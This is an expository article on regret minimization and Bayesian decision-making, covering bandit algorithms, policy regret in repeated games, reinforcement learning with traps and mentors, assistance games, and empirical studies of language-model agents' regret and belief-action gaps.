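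The agent also faced a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose correctly however accurate the predictor was, but Aryal and colleagues had told it the full structure of the problem, so it had nothing to learn. They acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

### How much the guarantees rule out

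Matolcsi thinks the infra-Bayesian approach is promising, but concludes that the guarantees proved so far for agents in general environments are "pretty weak". His coin-throwing agent shows why. Suppose each wet day costs the agent 3 coins, in addition to any that it throws away, and its hypotheses limit only the chance of rain on each day. A rule that wastes a coin whenever the weather has alternated so far still has low regret under every one of these hypotheses. When a hypothesis allows rain every day, that is the worst case, and it costs 3 coins a day. Alternating weather costs only 2.5 coins a day on average, including the wasted coin. It is therefore never the worst case, and the agent has no reason to prepare for it.

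Partial hypotheses do help with the square-free sequence. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that days divisible by 4 or 9 are always dry, with no limit on the others. A finite machine can express this, though it cannot produce the square-free sequence itself. Under this hypothesis nature can make it rain on two thirds of days, at a cost of 2 coins a day. If nature instead followed the square-free sequence, with rain on 61% of days, and the agent responded by throwing away a coin every day, the total cost would be 2.8 coins a day. Since this is more than 2, an agent with low regret under this hypothesis can't keep responding that way. The hypothesis protects the agent in a world it only partly describes, which no set of ordinary finite-state hypotheses does.

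The protection depends on having a hypothesis that accounts for most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned not to touch a hot stove and otherwise expects the worst. When the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, things are going better than any of its hypotheses can explain, and its guarantees no longer require it to leave the stove alone. An obvious fix is to add hypotheses on which the agent loses no more than some amount on average to the rest of the world, but the average has to cover some period. If the period is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate every such hypothesis. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may have to spend much of that life finding out whether the hypothesis is true.

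## Agents whose actions change what they see and what happens next

The commuter who picks a road every morning has a harder problem than the weather forecaster, because she never sees how long the other roads would have taken and her choices can affect the traffic she meets later. Suppose for now that one car makes no difference to the traffic. She has ten roads, and her loss each day is her rescaled travel time. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays.

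### Estimating the losses that stay hidden

Hedge cannot run here, since it needs every road's loss to update the weights. EXP3, the standard method for bandits when nobody knows how the losses arise, runs Hedge on estimates instead:

1. Pick a road at random, with probability proportional to e^(−η × its total estimated loss).
2. Divide the loss on that road by the probability of having picked it. The result is the road's estimated loss for the day. Every other road gets an estimate of 0.
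3. Add the estimates to the totals and return to step 1.

Suppose the commuter takes the coast road with probability 0.1, and its loss that day is 0.4. If she takes it, its estimated loss is 4, and if she doesn't, the estimate is 0. The average over her random draw is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4, which is the true loss. Every road's estimate is right on average in the same way, even though nine of the ten estimates are zero each day.

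The regret proof for Hedge still works, but one term grows. That term depends on the average squared loss across the roads, weighted by their probabilities, which is at most 1 when she sees the true losses. With estimates, a road that has probability p contributes p × p × (loss/p)² on average. This equals its squared loss, so N roads together can contribute as much as N. With the best learning rate, the bound becomes

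expected regret ≤ √(2TN ln N)

as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves. For ten roads and 1,000 days this is 215, compared with 34 for a commuter who sees every road's travel time. She needs 40 times as many days to reach the same average guarantee. The same survey shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. If one road is slightly better than the others, she has to try each of the ten often enough to notice.

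Her actual regret can be much larger than the average, because a road with a small probability gets a very large estimate on the rare days she takes it. A variant called EXP3.P gives every road a small minimum probability and adds a small bias to the estimates, which makes it possible to bound her actual regret with high probability. But for ten roads and 95% confidence, the bound over 1,000 days is about 1,185, which is more than she could lose. Over 100,000 days it is about 11,900, or 0.12 a day.

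### Bandits with a prior

A Bayesian commuter has a different reason to try unfamiliar roads. Suppose her usual road gets her to work on time on 80% of days. A new road has just opened, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is always clear and a 70% chance that it is always jammed. If she cared only about today, she would take the usual road. But after one trip she will know whether the new road is clear, and if it is, she can use it from then on.

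Suppose each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Staying with the usual road is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 8. If the new road is clear, trying it is worth 10. If it is jammed, she is late once and then goes back to the usual road, for a total of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Trying the new road is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7.2 = 8.04 on average, so she should try it.

The new road would be worth trying instead of any known road with a success rate below 81%, which is the new road's Gittins index. An option's index is the steady payoff that would leave the chooser indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option with the right to switch to the payoff later. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that always choosing the option with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. The theorem requires that the options be independent, that an option not change while she leaves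 it alone, and that each round count for less than the one before by a constant factor.

Being Bayes-optimal in this sense does not make her no-regret. If the usual road had a success rate of 82%, she would never try the new one, and if the new one were clear, she would lose an average of 0.18 a day forever. She accepts that risk because she gives days in the far future almost no weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the new road's index rises to 98%, so she would try it.

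Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior and takes the best action under it, is simpler and explores more. On the first morning the commuter draws "clear" with probability 0.3, and if she does, she takes the new road. Otherwise she draws again the next day. It takes her 3.3 days on average to try the new road, however good the usual one is, as long as the usual one is sometimes late. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a bound for the case where the chances for each road are fixed but unknown. With ten roads, it limits the regret over 1,000 days to about 107, half the bound for EXP3. But their bound averages over the prior and assumes that the roads do not change from day to day, while EXP3's bound needs no prior and holds even if they do.

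### When the environment responds

Hartline describes the classical model of online learning as stateless, because an action affects the payoff only in its own round. If the environment responds to past actions, the regret theorems still hold, but a learner with low regret may do very badly.

The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

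If the learner always cooperates, so does her opponent, and she earns 3 a round. Ordinary regret compares this with the 5 a round she would have earned by defecting against the same moves, so her regret is 2 a round. But she could not have earned 5 every round, because the opponent would have stopped cooperating after one defection. If she always defects, she earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, because the opponent defects from the second round on. Defecting is the best response to each of the opponent's moves, so her regret is zero.

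Policy regret corrects the comparison:

policy regret = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss that a comparator would have had if followed from the start)

For payoffs, the order of the subtraction reverses. The table covers 1,000 rounds, with "always cooperate" and "always defect" as the comparators.

| Play against tit-for-tat | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
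| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |

A no-regret learner such as Hedge will end up defecting almost all the time here. This objection to such methods goes back at least to de Farias and Megiddo. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* points out that a player who had used one would regret it very much on learning that the opponent had been playing tit-for-tat.

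Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe ordinary regret as comparing the learner's loss with what she would lose in a peculiar situation, where the adversary reacts to her real actions while she secretly plays something else. They also point out that a learner can keep this regret low by a kind of cheating. Suppose some action makes the adversary impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round. A learner who keeps repeating it has almost no regret, because every comparator does as badly as she does.

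### What a learner can achieve against a responsive opponent

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the adversary reacts only to the learner's first move. Suppose the learner has two actions, and the adversary works out which one she is more likely to take in the first round. If she takes it, every action loses 1 in every later round; otherwise, no action ever loses anything. Her expected loss over 1,000 rounds is at least 499.5, while always taking the other action would have lost nothing. Her ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

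De Farias and Megiddo give a version that works like a password. The learner and an opponent each choose heads or tails every round, and the learner wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent chooses at random, but if the learner's first ten moves are a secret sequence, the opponent plays tails from then on. An expert who knows the sequence wins every later round, but a learner without that knowledge has one try at guessing it, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

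Both examples depend on an opponent who never forgets. Arora and colleagues prove that if the adversary's response depends only on the learner's last m actions, a simple change to any no-regret bandit method gives low policy regret. The learner repeats each action for a block of τ rounds, then gives the method the average loss over the block as if it were a single round. In the first m rounds of a block, the adversary is still responding partly to her earlier actions. After that, he responds exactly as he would if she had always played the current one. If R(n) bounds the method's ordinary regret over n rounds, her policy regret is at most

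τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the middle term, but she makes fewer choices and so learns more slowly. With EXP3 and the best block length, the bound grows like T^(2/3).

Tit-for-tat has m = 1. With blocks of 11 rounds, a learner using EXP3 is guaranteed an expected total of about 1,600 points in 1,000 rounds, compared with 1,004 for constant defection. With blocks of 52 rounds, she averages at least 2.71 points a round over 100,000 rounds, so she must be cooperating most of the time. She doesn't need to know that her opponent is playing tit-for-tat, as long as her blocks are longer than his memory.

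De Farias and Megiddo's earlier method follows each expert for longer and longer stretches and judges it only by what it earned during them. The method eventually does as well as the best expert against any opponent they call "flexible", meaning that an expert's long-run earnings against that opponent do not depend on what happened before. Tit-for-tat is flexible, but an opponent who defects forever after a single defection is not, because a learner who tries defecting for one stretch permanently loses that opponent's cooperation.

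Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, report that the T^(2/3) rate is the best possible for bandits. They also prove that in some cases every way of playing has a lot of one kind of regret or the other. The table suggests that tit-for-tat is such a case, and a short count confirms it. Each time the learner cooperates, her ordinary regret against "always defect" rises by at least 1. Each time she defects, her policy regret against "always cooperate" rises by at least 1 on average. Defecting at the very end can lower that total by up to 3, because the opponent has little time to respond. Over 1,000 rounds the two regrets therefore add up to at least 997, however she plays.

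The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret methods such as Hedge, whose probabilities barely respond to the last few rounds. Each player then has low regret of both kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, both players end up defecting and earn 1 a round. Neither has policy regret under the paper's definition for games, which changes only the learner's last m moves, because no short run of cooperation would have changed what the other player did.

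Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that such opponents are hardly adaptive. Their own measure of regret allows comparators that respond to the history, such as tit-for-tat, and that change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret by this measure and each earn 3 a round. But the measure needs restrictions, because regret proportional to T is unavoidable in the worst case if the strategies have unlimited memory or the comparator may change too freely. Minimizing this regret is also computationally harder than minimizing ordinary regret, since the total loss is no longer convex in the learner's strategy.

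In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents that write themselves reusable instructions based on feedback. They compare the agent with other complete procedures, each working from its own history, so another procedure can't use an instruction merely because the agent wrote it. They prove that average regret approaches zero if, among other conditions, the agent generates good instructions reliably enough and follows them closely enough. A computer has checked the proofs, but whether a given agent meets the conditions has to be tested empirically.

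### Environments with states

Many environments respond to the agent in a regular way that it can learn. The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process. In each round the agent is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. The current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. A delivery robot's state, for example, might be its location and battery level. Making one more delivery earns a reward now but may leave the robot with an empty battery.

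A policy here is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent's regret is the reward it would have earned by following the best policy from the start, minus the reward it earned. This comparison accounts for how actions affect later states, so it is similar to policy regret.

UCRL2, which Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, learns without a prior by being optimistic:

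1. For every state and action, keep a range of rewards and transition probabilities that are consistent with the data so far.
2. Of all the worlds that fit within these ranges, find the one in which the agent could earn the most, and the best policy for that world.
3. Follow that policy until the number of times the agent has tried some action in some state has doubled, then return to step 1.

If the optimistic world is close to the real one, the policy is close to the best. If it isn't, the agent gets less reward than it expected, and the new data rule that world out.

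Posterior sampling is Thompson sampling for environments with states. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one world from its posterior, works out the best policy for that world, and follows it for the whole episode. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. If the prior is right, then given everything the agent has seen, the sampled world and the real world have the same distribution. So, on average, the best policy for the sampled world earns as much there as the best policy for the real world earns in the real one. The agent's expected regret therefore equals the average difference between what its policy earns in the sampled world and in the real one, and this difference shrinks as the data accumulate.

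Yueh and colleagues study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and their bound holds whatever method the opponent uses. The table covers the case where the opponent has only one action, which makes the game an ordinary decision process. H is the number of rounds in an episode, and T is the total number of rounds. D, the diameter, is the average number of rounds the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

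| Method | Assumption | Regret bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | The agent can get from any state to any other | 34DS√(AT ln(T/δ)) | Every such world, with probability 1 − δ |
| Posterior sampling | The world resets after each episode, and the prior is right | 37HS√(AT ln(SAT)) | The average over the prior |

The bounds are very similar, but UCRL2's holds in each world separately, whereas the bound for posterior sampling allows large regret in a world to which the prior gives little weight. Posterior sampling is usually easier to compute, though, because the agent solves one sampled world instead of searching all the plausible ones for the most favourable.

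Neither bound is useful over short periods. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, UCRL2's bound at 95% confidence exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 4.7 billion rounds. The bound's constants come from a conservative proof, and the method may learn much faster than they suggest. But some dependence on D is unavoidable, since Jaksch and colleagues also proved that in some worlds any learner's regret must grow at least in proportion to √(DSAT).

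An opponent who can also learn makes the problem much harder. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret takes an impractical amount of data if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how they respond over time, or if the learner has exponentially many policies to consider.

### Why agents rarely compute the Bayes-optimal policy

A Bayesian would ideally choose the policy with the lowest expected regret under its prior, taking into account the value of what it might learn along the way. This requires planning over every posterior it could hold and every state it could reach. With ten slot machines that each pay 0 or 1, there are about 10^40 possible tallies of wins and losses after 1,000 rounds. The Gittins index avoids this by treating each machine separately. This generally fails when actions also change the state, since the agent may have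 to give up reward in one place to learn something in another. Matolcsi therefore considers it more reasonable to expect a real algorithm to have low regret than to be exactly Bayes-optimal.

Posterior sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy can behave very differently. Suppose a new coin appears each day in the same one of 100 lockers. Each day, an agent may either open one locker or ask an attendant who knows where the coins are. The Bayes-optimal policy is to ask on the first day, which means missing one coin. Posterior sampling never asks, because it acts as if a sampled world were the real one, and an agent that knew where the coins were would have no reason to ask. It opens lockers one after another and misses 49.5 coins on average. Both methods are no-regret, because the agent soon finds the right locker and its average loss per day then approaches zero.

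### When low Bayesian regret means low regret everywhere

A Bayesian standard and a world-by-world standard can require the same thing in the long run. Suppose an agent considers countably many worlds, and its prior gives each a positive probability. Its regret in a world is its shortfall from the best policy for that world, so it is never negative. Rewards are scaled so that the average regret per round lies between 0 and 1. Then, as the agent's lifetime grows, its average Bayesian regret goes to zero if and only if its average regret goes to zero in every world. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states this theorem.

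**From the average to each world.** The Bayesian regret is a weighted sum of the regrets in the individual worlds. No term is negative, so each is at most the whole sum:

regret in world i ≤ Bayesian regret / prior of i

The prior of i is a fixed positive number, so if the Bayesian regret goes to zero, the regret in world i does too.

If regret per round goes to zero in each world, so does the Bayesian regret per round, which is the average over worlds weighted by the prior. For any ε > 0, some finite set of worlds has a total prior of at least 1 − ε. Since the set is finite, the weighted sum of regret per round over its worlds also goes to zero, and so eventually falls below ε. The remaining worlds contribute at most ε, since regret per round is at most 1. The Bayesian regret per round therefore eventually falls below 2ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0, it goes to zero.

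So a Bayes-optimal agent learns every world on the list if any method can. If a method's regret vanishes in every world, its Bayesian regret vanishes too, and the Bayes-optimal policy's Bayesian regret is no higher.

The theorem gives little information about any particular lifetime. If a world has a prior of 1/1,000, an average Bayesian regret of 0.01 limits the regret in that world only to 10, which rules out nothing. The Bayesian regret has to fall to 0.00001 before the limit reaches 0.01. Under log loss, the same prior adds at most 6.9 nats to the forecaster's total loss. A low prior is much more harmful here because an agent that neglects a world may never take the actions that would show it to be the real one.

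The proof also fails for regret against a fixed comparator class, because that regret can be negative, and negative regret in one world could offset positive regret in another. The theorem also does not show that a policy with vanishing regret exists, and for some sets of worlds there is none.

### Traps

A trap is an action whose harm cannot be undone. In the simplest example, an agent must choose between two doors in the first round. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The good door is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other.

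If the agent chooses the left door with probability p, its expected regret per round is 1 − p in the world where left is good and p in the world where right is good. At least one of these is ½ or more, however many rounds the agent plays, so no policy has low regret in both worlds. The agent can minimize its worst-case expected regret only by tossing a fair coin, which keeps it at ½ per round.

A Bayesian still has a best choice. An agent that gives probability 0.9 to the left door being good goes left and expects a regret of 0.1 a round. But if the prior is badly wrong, experience can't correct it in time, because the only informative data arrive after the decision. In the earlier examples about rain and roads, the learner had a few bad days before the data corrected its mistakes.

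The possibility of a trap can also affect an agent in a world that has none. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a day and can pull a lever once. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the lever raises its earnings to 0.55 a day and a 10% chance that the lever destroys the agent. Pulling is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 a day on average, so the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls. If the lever is safe, the agent forgoes 0.05 a day forever and never finds out. If its prior probability of destruction were 5% instead of 10%, it would pull at once.

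In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that such caution can stop even an ideal Bayesian agent, whose prior covers every computable world, from exploring. For almost any fixed way of behaving, some such prior makes the agent follow it as long as it earns reasonably high reward, because the agent believes that any departure would lead to very low reward forever.

Agents designed for low regret have the opposite fault. UCRL2 would pull the lever, since its data are consistent with the lever being safe, and a safe lever would give more reward. Posterior sampling would pull it with probability 0.9 in the first episode. Their guarantees don't apply here because the agent can't return from destruction, so the diameter is infinite and a reset is impossible. Matolcsi says the real world is full of such traps, "most notably death", and therefore regards them as a serious gap in the theory.

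### Asking before an irreversible action

An agent can avoid traps without testing them if it can ask someone who knows where they are. In the two-door problem, a Bayesian who gives probability 0.9 to the left door would use up to 100 of its 1,000 rounds to get a reliable answer. Posterior sampling would not ask, for the same reason that it ignored the locker attendant, so it needs a separate rule for when to ask.

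Vanessa Kosoy added such a rule in 2019 as part of a method she called delegative reinforcement learning. The agent uses posterior sampling but sometimes lets an adviser choose the action. She proved a regret bound that allows for traps and needs no resets, if the adviser never enters a trap and always has some chance of taking the best action. Her analysis covers finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

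Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell asked in 2024 how often an agent must ask a mentor for help if it faces a new situation every round and any mistake might be fatal. They proved that, in general, the agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But both its regret and its rate of asking can go to zero if the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations.

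Suppose, for example, that a robot must decide every day whether to drive across a frozen lake. The ice holds if its thickness is at least some cutoff, which a local guide knows and the robot does not. The robot crosses if the ice is at least as thick as on an earlier day when crossing was safe. It stays on the shore if the ice is no thicker than on an earlier day when crossing was unsafe. Otherwise, it asks the guide.

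The robot never falls through. If the thickness is an independent draw from the same distribution each day, it also asks few questions. It asks on day t only if that day's thickness is closer to the cutoff than every earlier thickness on the same side, and the chance of this is at most 1/t for each side. Over 1,000 days, the expected number of questions is less than 15. An adversary who controlled the ice could choose a thickness in the uncertain range every day, and the robot would have to ask every time. The same thing happens in the barometer game, except that the learner there makes errors instead of asking questions.

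In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to all Markov decision processes, including those with irreversible actions, again with regret and the number of questions both growing more slowly than T. These guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a careless mentor can meet them and still come to harm. They also depend on the agent knowing which situations are alike. If the robot moved to a saltwater lake, where ice of the same thickness is weaker, it would drive onto dangerous ice without asking.

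### Helping someone whose preferences keep changing

Unlike the guide on the lake, who simply answers questions, a helper often has to work out what a person wants from her actions while still learning how to read them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a repeated game between a human and an AI assistant. In each round the human has a preference that the assistant cannot see. She acts, the assistant observes her action and responds, and both get the same reward. Their regret is how much less reward they get than the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. One policy maps each preference to an action by the human, and the other maps each of her actions to a response by the assistant.

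If nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences in advance, the two can learn to work together. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose total reward falls short of 63% of the best pair's by an amount that grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy, the growth falls to √T. (The exact fraction is 1 − 1/e, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better one unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.)

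If nature instead chooses each preference after seeing how the two have played so far, regret proportional to T can be unavoidable. Suppose there are three possible preferences, and the human has only two signals. Both players get 1 if the assistant guesses her preference and 0 otherwise. After any given signal, the assistant can guess at most one preference with probability above ½. With only two signals, there is therefore always at least one preference that the assistant guesses with probability at most ½, whichever signal the human sends. In each round, nature can work out which preference this is and choose it.

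The pair therefore expects at most 500 points in 1,000 rounds. In hindsight, the least common preference came up in at most a third of the rounds. A pair that used its two signals for the other two preferences would have scored at least 667, so the regret is at least 167.

Hedge handles an adaptive adversary by randomizing. The human and the assistant may randomize too, but only separately. If they shared random draws that nature did not see, and both learned the preference after each round, they could run Hedge on all 72 pairs of policies and keep their expected regret to at most 46. Without shared draws, the human sometimes switches to a new signalling policy while the assistant is still interpreting signals according to the old one, and nature can choose preferences to exploit the mismatch.

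## Which model fits trained AI agents?

The assistant in that game can run a regret-minimizing algorithm because its designers chose one. Developers make most AI agents by training a neural network to predict text, then training it further on examples and rewards. Nobody writes down a prior, a comparator class or a learning rate, so researchers have to study such an agent's behaviour to find out which standard it comes closer to.

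### What behaviour would tell them apart

A Bayesian with an accurate prior also has low regret, as Mohri, Sanford and colleagues note in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026), so low regret does not show which model fits a trained agent. Other tests are more informative.

| Test | Bayesian who takes the Bayes act | Learner using Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The events follow a pattern that the prior covers | Regret can fall far below zero | Regret stays at or above zero |
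| An adversary punishes whichever choice is likelier | Regret grows in proportion to T | Regret grows at most like √T |
| The same events matter for a new decision | Uses the same probabilities | Needs new losses and comparators |

If an agent's regret is clearly negative, that is evidence against Hedge, because Hedge with a constant learning rate never has negative expected regret. The experts' shares always sum to 1, so at least one expert's share ends at least as large as it began. The learner's expected regret against that expert is at least zero, by the exact account of regret given earlier.

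In each round, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the option the agent is more likely to choose and 0 to the other. An agent that gives one of the options a 60% probability in every round has an expected loss of 0.6 a round. The better option loses at most 0.5 a round on average, so the agent's expected regret after 1,000 rounds is at least 100.

### Swap regret and counterfactual internal regret

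Economists who study learning agents often want a standard of rational behaviour that doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs. Ordinary regret is one candidate, but it can be low even when an agent makes some obvious mistakes. Suppose a commuter takes the coast road on 500 days and the hill road on 500 others. The table shows each road's average loss.

| Road | Days she took the coast road | Days she took the hill road | All days |
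|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hill | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Motorway | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Her average loss is 0.5, the same as the motorway's, so her regret is zero. But if she had taken the motorway whenever she took the coast road, she would have saved 0.3 on each of 500 days. Her swap regret is therefore 150. In general,

swap regret = (learner's total loss) − (smallest total loss after replacing every use of each action a by f(a), over all rules f)

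Calibration, described earlier, is the same requirement applied to forecasts. With only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, so the difference matters only with three or more actions.

Blum and Mansour showed how to turn Hedge into a method with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of Hedge for each action, and each copy produces its own probabilities over the actions. She then chooses probabilities p such that picking a copy according to p, and then an action according to that copy, selects each action with its probability under p. After the round, she gives each copy the losses multiplied by the probability of its action under p. The coast road's copy therefore shifts probability toward the road that does best on days when she is likely to take the coast road. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, a bound that Hartline gives limits swap regret to just over 300, compared with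 34 for Hedge's ordinary regret.

Even swap regret can fail to detect wasted information. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) describes a drug company that designs clinical trials and a regulator who approves or rejects its drugs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 drugs are good. The company can use either of two trial designs, and neither reveals anything about a drug's quality, but the regulator has a private source that tells her which drugs are good. Under design A, she uses this source and is always right. Under design B, she ignores it, approves every drug and is right 500 times.

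Her regret under design B is zero, because rejecting everything would also have been right 500 times. Her swap regret is zero for the same reason. Camara and colleagues compare such an agent to the hare in the fable, who can run in circles and still meet a deadline that forces the tortoise to hurry. They prove that if the company knows only that the regulator has low ordinary regret, no way of choosing trials can guarantee it low regret. (The company's regret here is policy regret, which counts how she would have responded to other trials.)

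The proposed remedy, counterfactual internal regret, lets the replacement rule depend on both what she did and what she would have done under each alternative design. The rule "do what I would have done under design A" is right 1,000 times, so her counterfactual internal regret under design B is 500 drugs.

Camara and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with well-calibrated beliefs has low counterfactual internal regret, because she already acts on what she knows. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, so a learner without a prior can also meet it if its choices make full use of the information they reveal. Low counterfactual internal regret is easier to check for in an AI system than in a person, because a tester can run copies of the system under every design.

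### Why training on prediction should produce a Bayesian

The case for the Bayesian description starts from how language models learn. Developers adjust the network to lower its log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the training data are sequences of zeros and ones, half from a source that produces a one with probability 2/3 and half from a source that produces a one with probability 1/3. The sequences are not labeled by source. Of those that begin with a one, two thirds come from the first source, so the next outcome is a one in (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9 of them. Log loss is lowest when the forecast equals this frequency.

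The earlier forecaster with the hypotheses "mostly ones" and "mostly zeros" would also give a probability of 5/9. A network that predicts these sequences as well as possible must give the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, whatever computation it uses. Its prior is the mix of sources in the training data, whether or not that mix reflects anyone's beliefs.

Kang (2026) surveys the theory behind this view in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Xie and colleagues (2021) argued that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can implicitly perform a Bayesian update when trained on many tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) gave conditions under which learning from examples in the prompt is equivalent to Bayesian inference.

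The argument has two gaps. A sequence that is very rare in the training data hardly affects the loss, so a network can predict it badly and still be close to optimal overall. The argument also covers only predictions, but an agent has to turn its predictions into actions.

Kang addresses the second gap by modelling agents as posterior samplers, which draw a hypothesis about their opponent at random and respond to it. In a broad class of repeated games, such agents approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing strategy alone, if each gives some probability to the others' true strategies. Experiments in five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, matched the theory. Agents that only predicted the next move had trouble sustaining equilibria that depend on future consequences, while posterior samplers that compared whole plans could sustain them. But Kang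 built the sampling into the procedure that ran the model, so the experiment is better evidence about agents designed this way than about how a model behaves without it.

### Beliefs and actions that come apart

A Bayesian's probabilities and utilities together determine which acts she may choose. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this link in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, collecting a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. Over 200 runs, it wrote out its reasoning before each of its 3,194 moves.

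Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity estimated its beliefs about its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. A formula fitted to its moves gave an estimate of how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value of the best move under those beliefs minus the value of the move the model made. For an exact Bayesian, the gap would be zero.

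| Average over all moves | Forced to move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Uncertainty of the estimated belief (entropy) | 1.49 | 2.09 |

When two moves differ in value by 0.47, the fitted formula makes the better one 1.6 times as likely as the other. Reasoning reduced the gap by over 40% even though the estimated beliefs became vaguer, so it seems to have improved how the model used information more than the information itself. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. Kang cites related findings by Yamin and colleagues, in which models gave probabilities that did not fit their decisions.

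This is evidence against an exact Bayesian, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The fitted values predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves, so errors in those values probably account for part of the gap. The formula also assumes some random choice, so even an agent that matched it perfectly would have a positive gap. The study doesn't support the regret description either, because the grid never changed and the model had no record of earlier moves, so it had no losses to learn from.

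### How much regret language models have

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, measured regret directly in GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The basic test had two actions with losses between 0 and 10. Each round, the model received the past losses of both actions and gave a probability of choosing each. The prompt did not mention regret.

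In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T, though the weaker models did worse. For GPT-4o, a curve in which regret grows like T^b was fitted over 500 rounds. The table compares GPT-4o's values of b with those of two standard methods, Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader. The latter adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result.

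| Losses | GPT-4o | Hedge | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian random | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A value below 1 means that average regret falls over time. Doubling the number of rounds lowers average regret by 10% at 0.85 and by 24% at 0.60. In these long runs, GPT-4o saw only each action's total past loss, which may have hurt its performance.

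Park and colleagues also had models play each other in six kinds of two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma, repeating each 20 times, and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in every type of game, and in most games it was often lower than that of the standard methods.

The results on specially designed sequences are more informative about which model fits. When the better action alternated, GPT-4 identified the pattern and predicted each round's losses. In another sequence, the losses alternated for a while and then stayed fixed, and GPT-4's regret was negative and well below that of the standard methods. It did much worse when it saw only the total losses, which hide the pattern. Park and colleagues could not rule out regret proportional to T against an adversary that gave a loss of 10 to whichever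 action GPT-4 rated more likely to be right and 0 to the other, or on an alternating sequence with some noise added.

The models had negative regret on patterns and high regret against an adversary, as the first table would lead us to expect of an agent that predicts and then acts on its predictions. Hedge would have done worse on the patterns and better against the adversary. But the evidence is mixed, because the models' explanations of their choices described averaging past losses and randomizing, which is closer to Hedge. These models are also old, and a current one might not be misled by the noise, and might recognize the adversary and respond as Hedge would.

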